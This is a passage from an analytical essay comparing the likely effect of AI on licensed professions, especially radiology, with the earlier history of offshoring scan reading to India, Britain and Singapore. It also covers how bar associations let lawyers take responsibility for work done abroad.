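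Technology executives and some economists hold a version of this view about office work in general. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Because Anthropic sells AI, his forecast needs independent support. Some comes from a theory of tasks that Levy and Yu applied to radiology in 2006.

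### Rules and tacit knowledge

Levy had worked out the theory two years earlier with Richard Murnane. All work involves processing information, whether an engineer is reading a report or a chef is tasting a sauce. For some tasks, people can write the processing down as step-by-step rules that cover every contingency. A new worker can learn such a task quickly, a manager can check it by sampling, and a firm can send it abroad with little risk of misunderstanding. A programmer can also turn the rules into software. Call centres followed this pattern, as the scripts that let foreign operators handle the calls also let computers handle some of them.

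Other tasks rest on tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot put into words. A radiologist recognises a tumour partly by its likeness to earlier cases, and nobody has written down the full procedure. American radiologists therefore train for five or more years after medical school. According to the theory, tacit work is hard to program because nobody can state the rules, and hard to offshore because few people anywhere have the training. Levy and Yu counted 256 places a year in India for training radiologists to an international standard.

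Many professions mix the two kinds of work. A simple tax return mostly requires following rules, while a complicated one takes experience to see which parts of the tax code apply.

Levy and Yu knew the boundary could move. Mortgage underwriters used to read each application and judge whether the borrower would default, but by 2006 a computer did this with an equation. Levy and Yu called the equation an inductive rule, meaning a rule drawn from past cases rather than from an expert's explanation.

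Their forecast for radiology relied on the same possibility. By 2006 the FDA had approved programs for reading only mammograms and lung images, and only as second opinions. But speech recognition had also looked out of reach twenty years earlier. Levy and Yu wrote that once computers could diagnose simpler images, the effects on the profession would probably be "greater than anything from Bangalore".

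Software was soon used on more American scans than Indian radiologists read, though they had read hardly any. By 2010 radiologists were using computer-aided diagnosis on about 74% of American mammograms, after Medicare began paying extra for it, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Radiologists still read every image, and large studies found that the programs did not help them catch more cancers. By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 700 radiology models, but the larger disruption that Levy and Yu had in mind has not happened. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but in 2025 American residency programmes offered a record number of places.

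### Software that learns from examples

Conventional software could do only what a programmer could spell out. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) calls this obstacle Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "We can know more than we can tell." Machine learning avoids the problem by estimating a statistical model from examples. The trade economist Richard Baldwin told Knowledge at Wharton that developers can train a model to recognize cats with a million pictures of cats and ten million of other things, without anyone having to say what a cat looks like. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays in the same way and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists.

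Computers can therefore now be programmed to do work that people cannot describe, provided there are many examples with clear answers. Baldwin considers a task safe if its questions and outcomes are unclear. By that test, radiology is less safe than Levy and Yu's theory implied. Its dependence on tacit knowledge kept foreign competitors few, but hospitals hold huge numbers of past scans with diagnoses attached.

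Software used to be limited to work that was easy to check, but software that learns from examples can also do work that is hard to check. A reviewer can compare a rule-based program's answer with the rule, but Baldwin notes that even the builders of a learned model do not understand exactly which clues it uses. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. The difficulty of checking is a good argument for the supervision view, because a client who cannot inspect the reasoning has more need of someone to answer for the result. Autor also expects AI mainly to advise and alert the people who make decisions.

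The theory's limit on how many people can learn the work may be weakening too. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), tacit knowledge passes only through an expert's direct involvement, as from master to apprentice. But *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models could extract much of this knowledge from records of experts' conversations and write it down. Novices who learned from the models' versions came closer to the experts than those who learned from the experts' own explanations. The method failed when it had only a few examples to work from, and conversation is very different from reading scans. But if written guidance can replace part of an apprenticeship, more people, including people abroad, could learn professional work.

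### Baldwin's remote workers and office software

*The globotics upheaval* (Baldwin, 2019) had already paired foreign workers with AI. Its "globots" are office software and telemigrants, people who telecommute from another country. Both compete for the tasks that office staff already do from home. Employers could hire telemigrants for perhaps "a tenth of the price", according to the interview with Knowledge at Wharton. Telemigrants can do anything "except be in the room", as Baldwin told Nelson in *Globots and telemigrants*. Software was already searching legal documents for patterns, which young lawyers used to do.

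Baldwin expected digital technology to eliminate jobs quickly while new ones appeared at the usual slower pace. He predicted that workers would respond with "shelterism", a demand for rules that protect some service jobs from both offshoring and AI. In slides from 2021, he compared this to the red-flag laws that slowed the first cars. Licensed professionals already have such rules, so his theory gives a reason to expect them to resist more successfully than other office workers.

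By December 2024 Baldwin instead expected AI to increase offshoring. *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation* (Baldwin, 2024) describes an experiment in which 100 American and 100 South African professionals drafted an email, devised an advertisement and analysed sales figures, half of each group with AI. The Americans scored higher on every task, but AI narrowed the gap. When other Americans guessed where each answer came from, they were right 60% of the time for unaided work and no more often than chance for work done with AI. Baldwin concluded that AI would bring more offshoring because it made foreign workers closer substitutes, and that it "doesn't automate work".

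The claim about automation has become less plausible. Developers now build agents that work for hours or days without help, and the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs treat this autonomy as the deciding factor in IESE's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026). If agents need little human help, the least knowledgeable workers may lose work to them, at home or abroad. The experiment also included no tasks reserved for licensed professionals, so it cannot show whether a licensing body would accept the South Africans' work.

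### The foreign professional and the AI system compared

The main reason AI is hard to keep out is its large supply. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or part of one. A person thinking for eight hours gets through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which suggests 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on programming tasks that take a person an hour, which suggests only 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a middle estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model can do, and other users want the same chips. Even so, the bottom of the range is about fifteen times the number of American radiologists in 2006. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*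 estimated that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to its November 2026 estimate.

AI's low price also makes it harder to keep out, though by less than the headline figures suggest. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests models on work from 44 occupations, set by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In blind comparisons, graders rated the best model's work as good as the experts' or better 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). The top score later rose to about 74%. The models worked roughly a hundred times faster and more cheaply than the experts, but that comparison excluded the cost of human oversight.

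That omission matters a great deal under a sign-off rule. Suppose a professional charges $100 for a task, software drafts it for $1, and checking the draft takes a quarter of the professional's usual time. The supervised version costs $26, of which $25 pays for the check, so a buyer looking for further savings would start there.

Offshore firms' main selling point was speed. When Singapore sent X-rays from its public clinics to India, the wait for results fell from two weeks to the same day. CheXNet can classify a scan in under a second at any hour, so nobody needs a reader in another time zone. The software can also run domestically, since rich countries, especially the United States, have most of the world's AI data centres. If software reads scans in the country where they are taken, Medicare's bar on care from abroad would probably not apply, and neither would the European data rules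 that worried Indian firms seeking British work. Medicare would still have to agree to pay for a reading that no doctor had signed.

AI is easier to keep out because one program can repeat the same error across many patients. A full-time American radiologist reads about 13,000 cases a year, and different radiologists make different mistakes. Malpractice insurance depends on that variety, because an insurer can offset one doctor's bad year with other doctors' good ones. With a widely used program, the insurer would face all the claims from a single fault at once. A participant in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of AI agents in health care, feared that software allowed to write in patients' records unchecked would make "terrible mistakes" given enough patients. The developer can also correct a fault everywhere at once, but only after someone notices it.

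Clients can also reach AI directly, which they could hardly do with foreign professionals. Radiology practices sent scans to Bangalore, so licensed people decided whether the foreign professionals got any work. Patients can consult a chatbot themselves, and Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day by late 2025. Much licensed work might be open to this kind of competition. *Remote Work Disrupts State Occupational Licensing* estimates that 35% of workers with state licences could deliver their services remotely, with a value of $1.6 trillion in 2024. Direct access makes advice very hard to restrict, but it helps clients much less when somebody else must accept the result, such as a pharmacist who needs a valid prescription or an insurer that pays only for a signed report.

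Foreign professionals have a clear advantage over software because they can hold a licence. Software cannot be licensed unless legislatures allow it, as the Cicero bill would.

### Why the legal barrier may be higher for software

Critics of the discontinuity view reply that this difference outweighs the others. Health law assumes that licensed people and institutions make the decisions and answer for errors, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. Software has not completed a residency, a board cannot discipline it, and it has no assets to compensate an injured patient. Medical AI does not yet have the legal personality that companies have, though *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* describes a dispute among scholars over whether to grant it.

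Insurers and regulators have acted accordingly. Works in Progress reports that malpractice contracts now often cover only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician", and that the insurer Berkley has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that wants software to sign its reports therefore has the same problem as the Indian firm that dropped its pilot service. The FDA also requires the maker of an autonomous program to show that it will reject any scan outside its competence, while the maker of an assistive program need only show that it matches tools already on the market. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) found that the FDA had cleared no autonomous prescribing service by June 2026, so Utah's prescription pilot runs without FDA clearance.

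The reply is right that the barrier is high, but a developer may have to cross it only once. NightHawk had to obtain state licences and hospital privileges for every radiologist it hired. A company that wins FDA clearance can sell the same program across the country, though retraining the model can require a fresh approval. Regulators have already let some software onto the market as a medical device, without a practitioner's licence. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* cites LumineticsCore, which the FDA cleared to detect diabetic eye disease, and ChestLink, which the European Union approved to report normal chest X-rays.

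The company that makes the software can also supply the missing assets. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the software's misclassifications. The promise applies only if the clinic follows the FDA label, which limits the test to good-quality photographs of adults not previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. A company can estimate its losses on a test that narrow, but would find it much harder for a general model that reads any scan from any hospital, since performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from hospitals that were not in the training data.

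## Why so few scans were read in India

The supervision, shortage and discontinuity views differ on what kept offshoring small. If the cause was licensing, insurance and payment rules, similar rules could limit the use of software. If the main cause was a shortage of trained people, software removes that cause, and offshoring is a poor guide to what comes next. Radiology is the best profession for distinguishing the two explanations, because the United States, Britain and Singapore all sought readings from the same small pool of Indian radiologists under very different rules.

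### The outcry in 2003

In 2002 radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston ran two experiments in the Bangalore reading room of Wipro, the Indian technology company. In one, Wipro's staff turned the hospital's scans into three-dimensional models. The other tested whether a radiologist in Bangalore could see everything available to a colleague in Boston, including the patient's earlier scans and records. Both experiments succeeded, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and by February 2003 James Thrall, the hospital's head of radiology, was planning a night service in Wipro's reading room. He wanted to staff it with his own radiologists and promised them their Boston salaries, but none would move to Bangalore.

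Thrall had ruled out Indian radiologists without American certification because he did not want others in the profession to think that the hospital was outsourcing its night work, but many thought so anyway. In January the Boston publication India New England News had reported that the hospital and Wipro would recruit American radiologists to work in India. It implied a salary of $100,000, when the average American job offer was $317,000. Levy and Yu add that a New York Times article that year wrongly suggested that a major teaching hospital, clearly this one, was starting to send scans to Indians without American certification. Thrall said that nobody outside the hospital's staff had read any cases. By November the hospital had forbidden Wipro to discuss their relationship, according to The New York Times' *Who's Reading Your X-Ray?* (2003).

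Accounts differ on why the night service never opened. Levy and Yu write that the hospital dropped the plan because of an overwhelming outcry from American radiologists, while Diagnostic Imaging attributes the failure to a lack of volunteers. Both could be true. Professional opinion and the reluctance of American doctors to live in India were enough to stop the project. No rule prevented it, since certified Americans giving preliminary reads from Bangalore could have met every requirement that the nighthawk companies met in Sydney.

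The model-building continued, with the hospital sending Wipro its night and weekend requests. Levy and Yu describe what is probably the same arrangement and say it began after a seven-month trial. Because this was technicians' work, it took no work from the radiologists who had protested.

### The night market

American rules required a radiologist who had trained in India to do a second residency in the United States. Most Indian medical graduates who trained in America chose other specialties. Of the few who became certified radiologists, only a handful returned to India.

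Arjun Kalyanpur left the Yale faculty for family reasons and founded Teleradiology Solutions in Bangalore. In late 2003 he and a partner were reading about 100 scans a day for more than 30 American hospitals. He told The New York Times that he was not taking anyone's job but "taking my own job with me."

By 2005 at least 1,000 hospitals, about a fifth of the American total, were buying nighthawk services. Nearly all the nighthawk readers were American-certified, although some commentators took the services' growth as a sign that American radiologists were under threat. The business depended on pooling scans. A small hospital's emergency department might produce half a dozen a night, too few to justify a night radiologist, but a company that combined the scans of many hospitals could keep a well-paid reader busy for a whole shift.

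Companies could pool scans without sending them abroad, and most did. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Report from RSNA* (2004), Thrall estimated that up to 30% of group practices used remote reading outside normal hours, but no more than 15% of that work went abroad. He thought at most 100 radiologists outside the United States were reading American scans, compared with 30,000 at home.

Estimates of the number of radiologists doing this work in India ranged from Thrall's figure of fewer than three to about twenty. Health Imaging's *Researchers* reported that Levy and two colleagues at MIT had found a single Indian group doing it, with three radiologists, and that Levy guessed there might be about 20 radiologists in the country doing the work. The 2006 paper put the number at about fifteen. The estimates probably differ because some include Indian-trained doctors who helped a certified radiologist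 without signing anything. Even fifteen is only one for every 1,800 radiologists in the United States.

### Virtual residents and draft readers

Two Indian services tried to use radiologists without American certification. Levy and Yu call one of them Firm B, and its history closely matches Wipro's. After failing to recruit certified radiologists, the company noticed that a local radiologist always reread nighthawk scans in the morning, and that American teaching hospitals let residents, who are not yet certified, read scans under a senior doctor's supervision. It therefore offered fully trained Indian radiologists as "Virtual Residents", who would send preliminary reads straight to American emergency departments.

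Eric Trefelner, who ran a nighthawk company in California, told Diagnostic Imaging that several callers from abroad had made a similar claim, that preliminary reads did not require certification. Even after Firm B had run a pilot for several months, insurers would not provide malpractice cover unless a certified radiologist in India reviewed the reports first. Without cover, Firm B could not attract customers, and it closed the service. The insurers' requirement is the clearest case of a rule stopping work that Indian radiologists were available to do.

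The other service was Wipro's drafting scheme, in which Indian radiologists wrote a report and a certified American edited and signed it. By the autumn of 2003, Wipro had put 10,000 studies through the scheme for four customers, although in 2004 Thrall called such "shadow" reading a loophole that nobody had yet exploited. The scheme had no obvious legal problem, and many Indian radiologists wanted the jobs, which paid $30,000 to $40,000 a year. It still did not grow into the network of 500 radiologists that Wipro had planned for 2005.

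Few scans were read in India partly because buyers were nervous. The New York Times reported that T. K. Kurien, who ran Wipro's health business, would not name the four customers. He said that any client who signed up would "get a lot of flak", and asked, "Wouldn't you be scared to death if it was being done in India?" Diagnostic Imaging reported on a survey at Yale in which referring doctors strongly preferred a local radiologist to a foreign one, all else being equal. Only 34% of the 350 doctors replied, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply.

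Payers had little reason to push for cheaper readings. Medicare divides its payment for a CT or MRI scan into a technical fee for the scanner's owner, which is 80% to 85% of the total, and a professional fee for the radiologist. Halving the cost of the reading would therefore save at most a tenth of the bill. Levy and Yu note that American insurers who wanted to spend less on imaging hired managers to cut the number of scans, and did not try to open the market to cheaper radiologists.

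### Medicare and the final read

Medicare's bar on paying for care abroad limited even the readers who met every licensing requirement. Because a radiologist in the United States had to produce the billable read, a practice that sent a scan abroad paid for two readings. This was worthwhile at night but not during the day, so the bar confined offshoring mostly to night work and kept cheaper readers abroad from replacing American radiologists.

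When CMS spelled the rule out in its manual, the restriction seemed to cover the Sydney and Zurich offices of NightHawk Radiology, the largest offshore reader. Diagnostic Imaging's *CMS makes it specific* reports that NightHawk responded by buying American competitors. One was the Radlinx Group, then the third-largest remote-reading company in the country, which it bought for $53 million. All of Radlinx's doctors worked in the United States, so they could produce final reads for Medicare patients and help NightHawk get the daytime work.

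### How many radiologists India could spare

India had no large surplus of radiologists who could have read foreign scans if these rules had changed. In 2005 its national association counted 5,500 active radiologists for 1.08 billion people, or about five per million. The United States had about ninety per million. At least a third of the Indian radiologists held a lower diploma that did not require a residency, and large city hospitals usually avoided hiring them as diagnostic radiologists. That left at most about 3,700 with training comparable to that of American or British radiologists.

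The number of radiologists in India was growing slowly, by 256 a year before retirement and emigration. Of 7,698 recognised training places across all medical specialties, 156 led to an MD in diagnostic radiology and 100 to an equivalent national diploma. Many Indian radiologists had specialised in one type of machine, such as ultrasound, because few hospitals had the full range. Sending scans to India did not change this, since the scanner and most of the fee stayed in the patient's country. Indian hospitals also wanted to hire the same radiologists. The president of the radiologists' association said that even Delhi did not train enough to fill its own vacancies.

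If all 256 of India's new radiologists each year had read only American scans, at the American pace of about 13,000 cases a year, each year's group would have read 3.3 million cases a year. Medicare's scans alone were increasing by about 7 million a year between 1997 and 2003. An economist at the American College of Radiology estimated that there was enough work in 2001 for another 7,000 radiologists, and India would have needed 27 years to train that many.

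Rules caused part of the shortage. The 256 places are those that the Medical Council of India accredited, and foreign regulators often relied on that accreditation. Some newer private hospitals had stopped seeking it because they doubted its value, so their graduates could work in India but not for clients abroad. Nobody had counted these graduates. Demand from abroad might have led India to train more people over time. A hospital group working with Firm B hoped to use American cases to move its training towards the American model. That would have taken many years, since Indian radiologists needed a medical degree, a year's internship and a three-year residency.

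### Britain

The British government had a stronger reason than American insurers to find more people to read scans. It ran the National Health Service (NHS), which employed roughly 90% of the country's doctors, and long waits for scans had become a political problem. A British radiologist told Levy and Yu that the wait for an MRI could reach a year in parts of the countryside.

Britain was also more open to foreign doctors. Radiologists from another European Union country could join the national register of specialists after a largely formal review. Radiologists from elsewhere, including India, could ask a national board and the Royal College of Radiologists to assess their training and experience case by case. Neither group had to repeat a residency in Britain.

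In June 2004 the NHS gave Alliance Medical a five-year, £95 million contract to scan patients in mobile MRI vans and interpret the images. The reaction was far milder than it had been in Boston. Radiologists received a pay rise at about the same time, and patients stood to benefit. Most radiologists also worked for the NHS, which one observer said was "like a bulldozer" that would flatten anyone in its way.

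Alliance did not have enough readers, so it subcontracted much of the work to EU radiologists, many of them in Belgium. Reports came back late, and Belgian and British radiologists used some terms differently, which caused misunderstandings. The Department of Health appointed a professor of radiology to oversee the contract and audit the readings. Alliance then moved much of the work to English-speaking radiologists, which gave Indian companies an opportunity. Firm B opened a British office and won some of the work, but used only radiologists who had trained and registered in Britain. It planned to move the reading to India once enough of its Indian radiologists had joined the British register.

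European privacy law made it hard to send scans to India. It barred companies from sending patients' data to a country outside the EU that lacked adequate legal protection, unless the patient agreed. Firm B and its partner had already met American and British standards for data security, but the rule depended on the country's laws, so they could do little about it. Asking patients for consent would have raised the subject of foreign doctors with people who had not thought about it.

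The Indian share of British reading remained small. The Royal College of Radiologists surveyed radiology departments in late 2009 for its *Teleradiology and outsourcing census*, and 63 of the 169 that replied had sent some reading to outside organisations in the previous year. Of these, 43 used companies whose radiologists were all based in Britain, and 13 used companies with a mixture. None used a company staffed entirely by non-UK radiologists, and seven did not know.

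Among British radiologists who answered the same survey, fewer than one in seven thought outsourcing had improved services. The College also opposed an EU rule that made remote readers follow the law of the country where they were based, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Royal college gets tough on overseas teleradiology*. It argued that patients could have weaker protection than under British law. One provider avoided the dispute by using only British radiologists, some of them living in Australia, as AuntMinnieEurope's *The U.K.'s great teleradiology debate* reported. NightHawk had done much the same for American hospitals.

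### Singapore

Singapore let Indian radiologists read scans more freely than either of the other two countries did. Because private practices paid better, its public system had less than two-thirds of the country's 150 radiologists, though it provided about 80% of the care. The health ministry argued that its trial of sending X-rays from two polyclinics to Bangalore would end the two-week wait for results and let public radiologists spend more time on CT and MRI scans.

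In two passages, Levy and Yu say the Indian company that did the work was Firm A, but in another they say it was Firm B. The Singapore Ministry of Health's *Teleradialogy Outsourcing Still Cheaper and Patients Benefit* (2006), an exchange of letters in the Straits Times, resolves this. In it, a trainee radiologist, Shoen Low Choon Seng, named the provider as Teleradiology Solutions, Kalyanpur's company, which matches the description of Firm A.

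Low's letter objected that the ministry had spent $2.3 million on a system to transmit images when it could have placed a radiologist in the clinic. He also argued that a Singaporean radiologist who made a mistake could be sued or struck off, which he thought impossible for a reader in India. The ministry replied that the clinic took 700 X-rays a month, so an in-house radiologist's salary would come to more than $30 an X-ray, well above the Indian price. It also said that the public healthcare group running the clinic was legally accountable to patients, just as Singapore's doctors were when they sent tissue samples to foreign pathologists. The ministry was relying on patients being able to sue a local institution, and did not say that Singapore could discipline the Indian radiologist.

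Levy and Yu attribute the rules that followed largely to radiologists' criticism, but some of the checks came before the letters. The ministry's reply appeared three days after Low's letter, and by then the College of Radiologists had inspected the Bangalore site and tested its readers.

On 10 March, after another radiologist, Si-Hoe Cheng Kit, complained of double standards, the Singapore Ministry of Health newly committed, in *Quality of Outsourced Radiology Assured* (2006), to randomised, double-blind tests of readings made in Singapore and overseas. Local radiologists had asked for more scrutiny of the Indian readers, and their own readings would now be tested too.

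### Separating rules from supply

The best evidence that rules mattered comes from Teleradiology Solutions, assuming that it is Firm A. The company employed both American-certified and Indian-certified radiologists. The Indian-certified radiologists could only assist on American scans, but they worked independently on scans from India and other countries. What they were allowed to do depended on where the patient lived, so a lack of skill cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is limited because the Singapore work was plain X-rays, while most American night work was CT and ultrasound, which could need broader training.

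Singapore provides almost no evidence of how many scans India could read, because the volume was so small that India could easily handle it. Two polyclinics with 700 X-rays a month each would produce about 17,000 a year, little more than one American radiologist reads. A British programme on the scale of the Alliance contract would have been a harder test, but privacy law and the wait for registration kept Indian companies from attempting one.

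In the United States, both the rules and India's shortage of radiologists limited offshore reading, but the rules did so at a much lower number of readers. India could have supplied far more than fifteen. Wipro thought it could hire 500, and the queue for its jobs suggests that it might have found many of them. Five hundred would still have equaled less than 2% of the American profession, and would have used up about two years of India's output of new radiologists. Rules, insurers and wary buyers therefore explain why America had a dozen or so Indian readers instead of several hundred, while the shortage explains why it could not have had many thousands.

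In 2006, Levy and Yu attributed the small number of scans read in India mostly to supply and demand. Their 2010 article puts national institutions and occupational rules first and then reviews the supply from India. The later emphasis fits the differences between countries better, but the earlier one is a better guide to how large the trade could have become.

This is a problem for the discontinuity view. Software can remove the shortage of readers, but American offshoring never came close to using all the available readers, so removing that limit would not by itself have changed much. The rules that stopped the virtual residents would still apply to software. The foreign cases fit the shortage view better. In Britain and Singapore, a government that paid for care and was held responsible for long waits was willing to look abroad, while American insurers and Medicare had no comparable responsibility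 for waits. But even Britain required Indian readers to join its register.

### Who reads from abroad in 2026

The nighthawk companies have since merged into a few large groups. Virtual Radiologic, founded by three University of Minnesota radiologists, bought NightHawk in 2010 and is now called vRad. Radiology Partners has owned vRad since December 2020, when it acquired the company along with the radiology business of the physician group MEDNAX. By November 2025, 688 radiologists were using vRad's platform to read 8.9 million studies a year, according to vRad (2025). In October 2026, RadNet, a chain of imaging centres, agreed to buy ONRAD, another remote-reading and staffing company (Imaging Technology News, *RadNet to Acquire Radiology Staffing Services Firm*, 2026).

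In August, Radiology Partners agreed to buy Everlight Radiology. Everlight has more than 800 radiologists working in over 40 countries and reads 2.5 million examinations a year for clients in Britain, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. The reported price of $1 billion comes from an Australian newspaper's anonymous sources (AuntMinnie, *Radiology Partners to acquire Everlight Radiology in $1 billion deal*). The purchase would put the largest American remote-reading company and a worldwide network of daytime readers under one owner. But Radiology Partners (2026) says each will keep its own markets, "with radiologists reading where they are licensed and credentialed".

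Medicare's rule gives the company another reason to keep them apart. The bar on care abroad is in federal statute, so CMS cannot lift it by rewriting its manual. Unless Congress changes the law, even an American-certified radiologist in one of Everlight's 40 countries could give only a preliminary read on a Medicare patient's scan.

Britain's shortage of radiologists is worse now than it was in 2004. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* estimates that the country is short of 2,313 consultant radiologists, a 32% shortfall. Health services spent £362 million that year on outside reading, overtime and temporary staff, more than twice the 2021 figure. Of this, £241 million went to private remote-reading companies, according to the College.

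Even so, the radiologists reading the scans are still on the British register. In *Setting the global standard in teleradiology*, Everlight Radiology tells NHS hospitals that its consultants are approved by the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers British doctors, and never work overnight. They can live in Sydney and read Manchester's night scans during their own day. The outside companies also draw on the NHS's own workforce. AuntMinnieEurope reported that in 2025 more than 600 consultants on the register had such a company as their designated body, usually their main employer, and that about 200 of them seemed to have left the NHS entirely. Some of the extra money has therefore paid for radiologists the NHS was already short of.

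An Indian company now reads British scans on a large scale, but much of the reading seems to have stayed in Britain. In 2024 Apollo Radiology International, part of an Indian hospital group, bought the reading business of InHealth, which serves the NHS, according to AuntMinnie's *Apollo adds to teleradiology footprint with InHealth Group buy*. Apollo's British branch requires its radiologists to be on the GMC's specialist register, according to Apollo Radiology International's job advertisement *Consultant Radiologist*. The branch's accreditation schedule from UKAS (2025), the British accreditation body, lists its remote reading locations as "UK wide".

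Apollo had earlier tried moving the radiologists instead of the scans. BioSpectrum India's *Apollo Hospitals partners with Royal College of Radiologists* (2018) described a scheme, begun that year, under which Indian radiologists worked in Britain for fixed terms. Two decades of shortage have made Britain more willing to pay for outside reading and to recruit abroad, but Britain still requires a registered specialist to read the scan.

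Radiology Partners also has software that interprets a scan and drafts a report for a radiologist to review and sign. In 2003 Wipro was paying junior radiologists in Bangalore to draft such reports. Radiology Partners intends to offer the software to Everlight's radiologists in each country where regulators clear it.

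## How lawyers, accountants and engineers took responsibility for work done abroad

The supervision view assumes that a profession can delegate much of the labour and still take responsibility for the result. Radiology is a weak test of this, because American radiologists sent so little work to India and reread most of what came back. Lawyers, accountants and engineers could delegate more. For example, a law firm that bought research from Mumbai did not redo it.

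Between 2004 and 2012, professional bodies in law and accounting agreed to allow offshoring if a licensed person supervised the work, told the client something about it and took responsibility for all of it. Engineers already had a similar but stricter rule. Some of these similar-sounding conditions forced people to change how they worked, while firms could meet others by adding a sentence to a form letter.

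### What the bar associations allowed

Legal offshoring was still small when the bar associations began to address it. *Outsourcing Overseas* (Hierschbiel, 2008), a column for Oregon lawyers, repeated estimates that about 100 companies employed 600 to 800 Indian lawyers on such work, worth perhaps $80 million a year. Forecasters expected the work to be worth $4 billion by 2015, so the associations had reason to settle the terms early.

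In 2006, the Los Angeles County Bar Association issued the first ethics opinion on outsourcing legal work, according to *Ethical Considerations Relating to Outsourcing of Legal Services by Law Firms* (Ham, 2008), a practising lawyer's review of such opinions. The association's ethics committee considered a lawyer who paid an out-of-state company to draft a brief. It allowed this provided that the lawyer was competent to review the draft, remained responsible for the final version, protected the client's secrets and did not charge an unconscionable fee. The company also had to be free of conflicts of interest with the client.

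The New York City Bar followed in August with Formal Opinion 2006-3, which a speaker at an outsourcing conference called the leading opinion, according to Prism Legal. New York counts anyone without a New York licence as a non-lawyer, so an experienced Indian advocate has the same standing there as a paralegal. The city bar therefore never had to decide whether Indian legal training was good enough. It left that to each New York lawyer, who had to get the worker's CV, check references, interview the worker by telephone or web link, keep in touch during the job and check the finished work.

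The city bar saw little point in "reflexively" telling clients about every piece of foreign help. It wanted lawyers to get the client's consent in advance if foreign workers would see confidential material. It also favoured telling clients about the help if they expected only the firm's own staff to handle the matter, or if non-lawyers would play a significant role in it.

San Diego's bar association set a different limit, telling lawyers not to outsource work, even to a supposed expert, unless they knew the subject well enough to evaluate the result. The duty called for "informed review, not blithe reliance", a phrase that the New York City Bar's *Report on the Outsourcing of Legal Services Overseas* repeated in 2009. Under this rule, a lawyer who knows no patent law cannot make up for it by hiring someone in Bangalore who does. The American Medical Association's older policy on AI sets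 a similar requirement for its "qualified human".

Florida's committee saw "no ethical distinction" between an overseas provider and a local one. The North Carolina State Bar was more cautious. It withdrew a first draft for further study, then in April 2008 adopted an opinion that allowed only limited support services and required the client's informed consent in advance. It told lawyers not to hire a foreign assistant if distance, language or time zones prevented adequate supervision.

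### Formal Opinion 08-451

The most complete statement of lawyers' responsibility for outsourced work is *ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008), from the American Bar Association, whose model rules form the basis of most states' rules for lawyers. The association's ethics committee called the outsourcing trend "a salutary one for our globalized economy", and included in it everything from using a local photocopying shop to having foreign lawyers develop legal strategies. The committee found nothing inherently unethical in outsourcing, and explained what each of a lawyer's ordinary duties would require when work is outsourced.

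The committee allowed a lawyer to do all the work, delegate it to juniors or buy it from a contractor, as long as the client got competent service. But the lawyer had to choose the contractor with care. The committee suggested finding out whether the country's legal education resembles American training, since in some places people can call themselves lawyers after very little training, and whether its authorities discipline lawyers effectively. If either answer was no, the American lawyer could still use the worker but should scrutinise the work more closely.

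The rules on supervision require lawyers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their helpers act compatibly with the lawyers' own obligations. A comment to one of these rules referred only to lawyers within a firm. The committee did not accept that this limited the duty to colleagues, because lawyers would then owe less care in supervising outsiders. It conceded that electronic communication might not be enough to monitor people thousands of miles away, and suggested a personal visit in some cases. For sensitive work, it also suggested looking into the contractor's premises, computer network and perhaps its rubbish disposal.

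The firmest condition concerned confidential information. In 1988 the association had decided that a firm did not usually need to tell clients about a temporary lawyer it would supervise as closely as an employee. *A Qualified Yes*, an ABA Journal article by one of the association's ethics lawyers, explains that the committee departed from that opinion because firms rarely supervise an outsourcing company so closely and its workers answer to a different employer. In a typical outsourcing arrangement, a lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before revealing anything confidential. Sorting a client's documents requires seeing them, so in practice lawyers had to ask for consent to most offshore work, though pure legal research might not require it.

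The rules on fees limited what a firm could earn from cheap labour. According to Ham, a firm that bills a contract lawyer's work as its own legal services may add a surcharge without disclosing it, as long as the total is reasonable. A firm that passes the cost on as an expense may add only overhead, unless the client has agreed to more. The committee noted that off-site work may involve almost no overhead, in which case the client should pay the cost of the work plus a reasonable charge for supervision. A firm that billed this way would make little from offshoring, which may help explain why the pressure came from clients. Ham cites reports that clients had asked large firms such as Jones Day and Kirkland & Ellis to send basic tasks to India, where lawyers did them for as little as $20 an hour.

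The last duty was not to help anyone practise law without authorisation. The committee had no authority to define the practice of law in any state, but it observed that a person without a licence may ordinarily work for a lawyer who has one, if the lawyer remains responsible and nobody presents the helper as a licensed lawyer. A company in India may therefore be breaking the law if it drafts a will for an American customer, but it can draft the same will for an American lawyer.

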